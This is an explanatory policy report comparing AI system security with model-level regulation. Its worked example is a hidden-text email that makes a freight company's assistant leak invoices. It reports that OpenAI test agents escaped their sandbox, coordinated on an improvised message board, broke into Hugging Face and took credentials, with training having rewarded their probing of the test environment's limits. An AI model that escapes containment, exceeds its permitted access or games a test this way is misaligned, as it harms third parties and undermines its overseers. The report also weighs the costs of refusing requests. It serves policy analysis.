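Two technical standards can help define what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean in practice, though neither is binding by itself. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. They cover a system's whole life, from staff training and secure design to the disposal of old models and data. In 2024, NIST extended its guide to secure software development with practices for generative AI, including the protection of training data and weights.

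A standard gains force when a law or contract refers to it. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A buyer can also write the ETSI requirements into a contract and then sue a supplier that ignores them. Standards are much better at specifying who may open a file than how well a model must resist planted text, because a test that was hard last year may be useless for measuring resistance to this year's attacks.

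### Ways to enforce a duty

An audit can find a weakness before an attacker does. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and the results can go out of date quickly. An auditor who approved LiteLLM's rebuilt release process in the summer of 2026 would have seen real improvements, but attackers got past them in October. Audits are more convincing when the auditor attacks the system rather than reading about its defences, and when the regulator sees the full report.

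Incident reports cost less and show which attacks work in practice, which would help fill the gaps in the evidence on how fast attacks are growing. But they depend on companies noticing incidents and admitting to them. If reports lead quickly to fines, companies have a reason not to look hard for incidents. A regulator can reduce this problem by punishing concealment much more severely than an honestly reported failure.

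The same arithmetic applies to fines for defenders as for attackers. Suppose a developer could save €50 million by skipping a security measure. The threat of a €600 million fine would justify the measure on its own only if the developer put its chance of being fined above about 8 percent. A $1 million fine would not be enough even if punishment were certain. The developer has other reasons to protect its weights, since it would lose an expensive asset if they were stolen. It has less reason to prevent harm to other people, so fines matter most there.

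Liability makes the party at fault compensate the victim, and it doesn't require a regulator to inspect systems in advance. But courts are slow, and the victim has to show who was at fault, which is difficult when a model, a connector and a customer's settings all contributed to the harm.

A large buyer can act faster. A government that buys an AI agent can demand test results, prompt notice of incidents and a right to inspect, and refuse to sign without them. The freight company can't do this with a leading developer, which offers small customers only standard terms. The company benefits only if the developer makes the improvements for all its customers.

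Insurers can reward good security with lower premiums. If the freight company has a 2 percent chance each year of a leak that costs €500,000, the expected loss is €10,000 a year. If requiring a clerk's approval cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to €2,500, and an insurer could lower the premium by part of the difference. But insurers need reliable loss figures, which hardly exist for prompt injection. They also prefer customers whose losses are unrelated. The same malicious email may work against all companies that use the same model, so an insurer may limit its cover for such losses or exclude them.

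### Who answers when the freight company's assistant leaks data?

Suppose the email with hidden white text gets the assistant to send a stranger last month's invoices for 300 customers. Three weeks later, several customers receive convincing fake invoices, and the company works out what happened.

The freight company's duties are the clearest. The invoices contain names and contact details, so under the GDPR the company must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people concerned is high, it must tell them too. It also had to protect the data with appropriate measures. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate, though a breach doesn't by itself prove that they weren't.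 The freight company would have to explain why the assistant could send attachments to unknown addresses without asking anyone.

The freight company could answer that the developer sold it a model that follows strangers' instructions. The developer would reply that it had published the model's attack success rate and advised customers to limit what agents can do. Both would be partly right, because only the developer could have made the model more resistant and only the freight company could have removed the "send" tool. The maker of the mail connector could also have offered a list of approved recipients. The security vendor SOCRadar describes the general problem as a gap between what the AI Act requires and what companies can enforce, because most of them use models and products they don't control.

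AI law does little to settle the argument. An email assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not apply even after 2027. Article 55 requires the developer of a sufficiently capable model to protect the model and its infrastructure, but the attacker took neither. Arguably, a model that follows planted instructions is itself badly protected. No regulator or court has decided that yet, and such a broad reading would put nearly every developer in breach. The freight company may qualify as a "downstream provider" because it built its own software around the model. Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office about the developer. A complaint can start an inquiry but doesn't bring compensation.

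If the connector runs on the company's own computers, its maker may have to report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act. This duty depends on whether the attacker exploited a flaw in the connector, which followed the assistant's instructions exactly, or only a flaw in the model. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix, but if prompt injection can't be fully fixed, it is also unclear what counts as one.

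Contracts will probably decide who bears most of the loss. If the developer's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, and the assistant costs 40 dollars a day, the company could recover at most 14,600 dollars of a 200,000 dollar loss and would bear about 93 percent of it. The EU's new product-liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But only individuals can claim under them, for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, so the company could not use them to recover losses from leaked invoices.

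A fairer division would make each party responsible for what it could have prevented. The developer would be responsible for misleading test results or a known flaw it didn't fix, the connector's maker for unsafe default settings, and the freight company for giving its assistant permissions it didn't need. Courts may arrive at something like this case by case, but until then the smallest party has the clearest duties even though it has the least influence over the model.

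### Can compliance displace security?

Many security engineers worry that rules like these lead companies to produce documents without making their systems more secure. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that policies and staff training don't show how a system performs against an active attacker. Synack sells security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the defences that failed against adaptive attackers support it, because a company could have cited the inventors' test results for those defences in a compliance file.

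Reporting also takes up skilled people's time when they are most needed. In the first three days after an attack, the same few engineers may have to remove the intruder, replace credentials and help write two reports for the authorities. A law can also give developers a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that promises eight layers of protection and builds seven has broken the law, but one that builds only three may not have if all it promised was "appropriate measures".

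The usual reply is that without legal duties, many companies would do neither the paperwork nor the security work. Duties that bind every developer would also answer Anthropic's objection to adopting RAND's SL4 when other developers don't. Paperwork can also reveal problems. When the Commission asks a company how many incidents it has had, the company has to find out, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest that some companies don't know.

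The value of a security rule depends largely on the evidence it makes a company produce. Results from an independent team's attack, including the method and the number of attempts, help engineers fix the flaw and are harder to fake than a policy document, which proves little. The EU's Code already calls for outside security reviews, while California asks developers only to describe their approach to securing model weights. Small companies need something simpler, such as a short list of permissions that an agent must not have by default. At the freight company, requiring a clerk's approval before an assistant emails a new address would prevent more leaks than a long risk assessment.

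## Can securing AI systems replace regulating the models?

Security can replace only part of model regulation. It protects AI systems from outsiders and dishonest employees, but it does little about a paying customer who asks a model for dangerous help, or a model that does damage without being attacked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The laws then in force either did not cover the incident or covered it only if interpreted broadly.

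### How model-level regulation works

Model-level safety regulation attaches duties to what a model can do or how it behaves. Lawmakers first have to decide which models count. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training, because the developer can calculate it in advance. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the training program performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, so this one would fall under the Act's strictest rules for models. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ and would not cover it.

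Compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. A capability threshold is more direct, because the duty begins when a model can do a particular thing. Some developers already use such thresholds internally. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it now requires the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. However, someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether a capability threshold applies to it.

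Testing before release is still voluntary under American federal policy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 tells agencies to set up a framework in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a stricter bill, the American AI Security Act. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only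 after following the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so the law would be weaker if the NSA had too few staff to finish its reviews on time.

Some proposals would also let the government stop a model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises one, a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models for serious risks and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. This bar is high, because the judge would have to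 accept a forecast of harm far greater than any disclosed incident has caused. The draft would also override some state laws, which would benefit Anthropic.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

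The government has already held back models without such a law. Lawfare reports that after the June export-control directive on Anthropic's models, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that export controls now work as a "kill switch" with serious due-process problems. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Securing AI systems | Regulating models |
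|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | Theft, tampering, hijacked agents | Dangerous help to users, and harm a model does unprompted |
| Assumed adversary | An outsider or a dishonest insider | A legitimate user, the model itself, or nobody |
| Who is bound | Potentially everyone who builds or runs a system | A small number of developers |
| What inspectors can measure | Access rights, updates, attack success rates in a stated test | Training compute, test scores, behaviour in a stated test |
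| Main costs | Staff time, slower work, less useful agents | Testing, delayed releases, refused requests |
| Reach over open-weight models | Each user can secure their own copy, but nobody can keep the weights in | Strong before publication, weak afterwards |

Securing AI systems and regulating models place the burden on different parties. The freight company has to protect its email assistant whichever model it uses, but it has no duties under a rule about pre-release testing. It would notice such a rule only if a better model arrived late or refused a harmless request.

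Some security measures are easier to inspect than a model's capabilities. An auditor can check whether a server requires a login, but if a model fails to plan a cyberattack in a test, that shows only that these testers could not get it to succeed. Someone with better tools or more patience might. Tests of resistance to prompt injection have the same weakness.

Regulators also need people who can judge the tests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. The Commission sent its August requests for information to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one specialist per company. The unit does not have to handle the copyright questions, but it would struggle to repeat every developer's tests.

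### The case for security first

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people were wrong to treat safety as a property of AI models. Their essay, Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse and uses phishing as an example. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open a link. Nothing in the text is necessarily malicious, because the harm is in the linked page, which the model never processes. To keep its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

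They make the same point about biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that never helped with a weapon would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context later. None of these cases involves a jailbreak, so a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not help.

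Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where the harm happens. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still want developers to test their models, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because finding a danger it cannot remove leaves a developer worse off than not looking.

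The argument is convincing for phishing but weaker for rare and very serious harms. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a criminal, and refusing that request prevents $100 of harm. If each wrongly refused customer loses $1, refusing all 10,000 requests costs customers about $10,000 and prevents $100 of harm. Now suppose one in 10,000 questions about a dangerous laboratory technique comes from someone planning an attack, and refusing to answer it prevents an average of $1 million in harm. If each honest scientist loses $20, refusing all 10,000 questions costs scientists about $200,000 and prevents $1 million in harm. These amounts are invented, but they show that refusing can do more good than harm even when a model lacks the context to tell users apart.

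Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. They want models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, prompt injection and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend). In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe agrees with several of their points but rejects their general rule. He thinks some measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

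Agents have changed the argument since 2024. The chatbot in the phishing example handled only the email, but an agent that also builds the false login page and sorts the stolen passwords handles the whole crime, so its model has much more context for deciding whether to refuse. A careful criminal could hide that context again by dividing the work between several accounts.

Governments also moved towards "security" in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name does not include "security", but the centre concentrates on national security risks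 and weaknesses in foreign AI systems. Its agreements with developers are voluntary.

These changes support the security-first position less than the names suggest. "Security" mostly means national security, and both institutes still test what models can do, which is the central method of model-level regulation. OpenAI (2026) cites the British institute's finding that models like GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to carry out long cyber operations. The governments narrowed the list of harms and relied on cooperation instead of new legal duties, but they did not decide that protecting systems makes testing models unnecessary.

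### What security leaves out

Suppose a laboratory technician pays for an account, logs in with her own password and asks a model to help her make a virus spread more easily. She hasn't stolen anything or tampered with the system, so nothing would trigger the usual security controls. The obstacles are the model's refusal, the developer's monitoring of its customers, and controls on laboratory materials.

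Monitoring falls between the two approaches. It is hard to tell what someone is planning from a single question about growing cells, but a hundred questions from one account may show it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this retrospective detection much easier than building safety into the model, and suggest minimum standards of monitoring and reporting for anyone who hosts a model. But when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no host to monitor them.

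A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Limiting its permissions helps, and would have helped in the Replit case, but it helps less when the model is good at getting around limits. Security engineers usually plan for an attacker who starts outside the system, but a misbehaving agent is already inside, with working credentials and a task to finish.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and it ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the public site for models and datasets, largely to find material that would help them pass the test. No one told them to do this. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about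 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. OpenAI says the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran programs on dozens of its servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. The agents also used people's accounts on four other services and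 took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing that the attackers were another company's test subjects. Its security team responded as it would have to a criminal gang. This supports the security-first view, because a potential victim needs good defences whatever the intruder's motives. But those defences only limited the damage, and a smaller organisation might not have noticed the intrusion.

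OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. In early July, the security team responded to a related outage, but the people in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. An OpenAI alert led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

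CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the failure was as much one of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to pursue what its developer intends, as of security. During a training run, the model tried to probe the limits of the test environment more and more often, and training rewarded some of these attempts. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Tighter isolation would not have changed what the model had learned to do when it got stuck.

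OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The weights were presumably the same, so this strongly supports the claim that safety depends on the setting in which the model runs. But if a hundredfold drop had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and agents that share discoveries need only one of them to succeed.

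OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it used in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is probably optimistic, because the company knew by then what to look for, and an alert helps only if somebody understands it. No outsider has tested the claim. Mission Local reports that the two research groups OpenAI invited to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

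The incident resembles the three break-ins by Anthropic's models and a case that Meta disclosed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that OpenAI's agents had already flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages in May, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It also reports that an Australian government health portal was breached in June. OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that other developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them, so these cases do not show which developer's models misbehave most.

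### Which rules would have applied?

California's SB 53 was the most obvious candidate, but a state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, and has further conditions:

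- The behaviour must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.
- It must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED says the first condition excludes OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the second condition is the hardest to meet, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Reporting is meant to help officials decide whether to investigate, but a developer would often need a full investigation to know whether the conditions apply. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents the same way.

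LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, notes that the main model may also have been too small to count, because public information does not settle whether OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. LawAI would attach the reporting duty to the developer, so that it covers all of a large developer's models, including internal ones. It also wants California to require a report whenever a model attacks another system or gets round its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. Staff can observe these events, so a developer would not have to judge how close the model had come to causing a catastrophe. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI supports a stricter version.

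The EU's rules fit better, but only with some interpretation. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, but the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, though the guidelines don't bind courts. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing, so it matters that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, two days before agents began to break into Hugging Face's servers. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack brought the whole incident within the Act, including the actions of the internal model. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not the one involving Ruby packages.

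Computer-misuse law covers break-ins, but it was written with human intruders in mind. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the US government has not charged OpenAI, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program by the student Robert Morris that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because Morris was convicted for intentionally entering other people's computers, even if he did not mean to damage them, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company can be liable when the intruder is an autonomous agent, which the statute does not clearly answer. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the question in court and Congress to extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such intrusions. Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's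 autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a similar gap in Britain's 1990 law.

The proposals for testing before release would have missed the main model. The NSA could not have reviewed it under the American AI Security Act, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. Sol would have needed a review, but delaying its release would not have stopped OpenAI from testing it internally. Anthropic's draft covers the use of a model as well as its release, but the damage was far below the level at which a judge could intervene.

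California's earlier bill, SB 1047, might have done more. It would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the incident, though he has a political interest in saying so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". An auditor might well have asked why OpenAI's monitors did not run on its most dangerous tests. The shutdown requirement would have helped only after someone noticed that a model needed to be shut down.

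The rule that best fits the incident would have required OpenAI to isolate and monitor any model above a certain level of cyber ability during training and testing. It would use a model's ability, as model regulation does, to decide when security requirements apply. Cameron draws a related lesson in *The five-day gap*, that governance should target the whole system through which a model can act. But regulators still need to know something about the model to decide which systems deserve this much attention.

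### Where each approach needs the other

Conditions on a model's release work only while the developer controls the model. A thief who has the weights can ignore every condition, and a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards. A government that spends months deciding who may use a model therefore has to make sure nobody steals it in the meantime.

Security planners, in turn, need tests of what models can do. The measures that RAND lists for its highest security levels are expensive and would be wasted on a weak model. A developer can decide which level is worth paying for only if it knows what a thief could do with the weights. The same tests help other defenders. If a model becomes able to carry out a whole break-in by itself, hospitals and water companies need to know before criminals have a similar model.

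Testing can also create the danger it is supposed to measure. The EU's Code of Practice calls on developers to report what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability, and the AI Act requires adversarial testing. To measure that ability accurately, testers often have to remove safeguards, as OpenAI did. A law that requires such tests without also requiring strong containment could cause more incidents like the one in July. Containment also burdens developers. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen its systems and reported significant costs and delays to its research.

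Open-weight models are hard to control through either security or regulation. Developers permanently lose control of weights that are published, just as they do when weights are stolen. A rule can prevent publication, but only in countries that adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging each release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond existing models and ordinary tools. In 2024, they and their colleagues found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in producing intimate images without consent. The finding on software flaws needs rechecking because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

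A ban on publishing capable models would also take them away from defenders. Hugging Face used open models to reconstruct what the intruders had done. A company can run an open model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send records of a break-in to an outsider or depend on another developer's filters.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Security engineers want as few people as possible to have access to the weights and to know how a developer protects them, but outside evaluators need a good deal of that access and knowledge. California's law requires the state's published incident summaries to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text on Counsel Stack. These omissions protect developers from attackers, but they can also hide a mistake that others are about to repeat. LawAI points out that officials may not pass incident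 reports to other developers exposed to the same failure.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was unusually open for the industry, but still limited. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to its records, and they published 91 pages of analysis, but OpenAI chose the period they studied. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it began on 26 June. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI's staff first noticed the behaviour. The public therefore knows far more about what the agents did than about why the company did not stop them.

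Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and each additional person with access to the weights is someone a thief could bribe. These risks justify delaying some details and making evaluators work on the developer's premises without taking copies, but they are poor reasons to stop an investigator from asking who knew about a problem and when.

Governments could do some of this work confidentially. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Officials with clearances could see more than METR did, but the public would have to trust their conclusions, and a government office that collects details of every leading model would itself be worth attacking. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights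 on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight is becoming harder as models become more powerful. Using government reviewers for the most sensitive tests and independent auditors for the company's conduct would cover more than either could alone.
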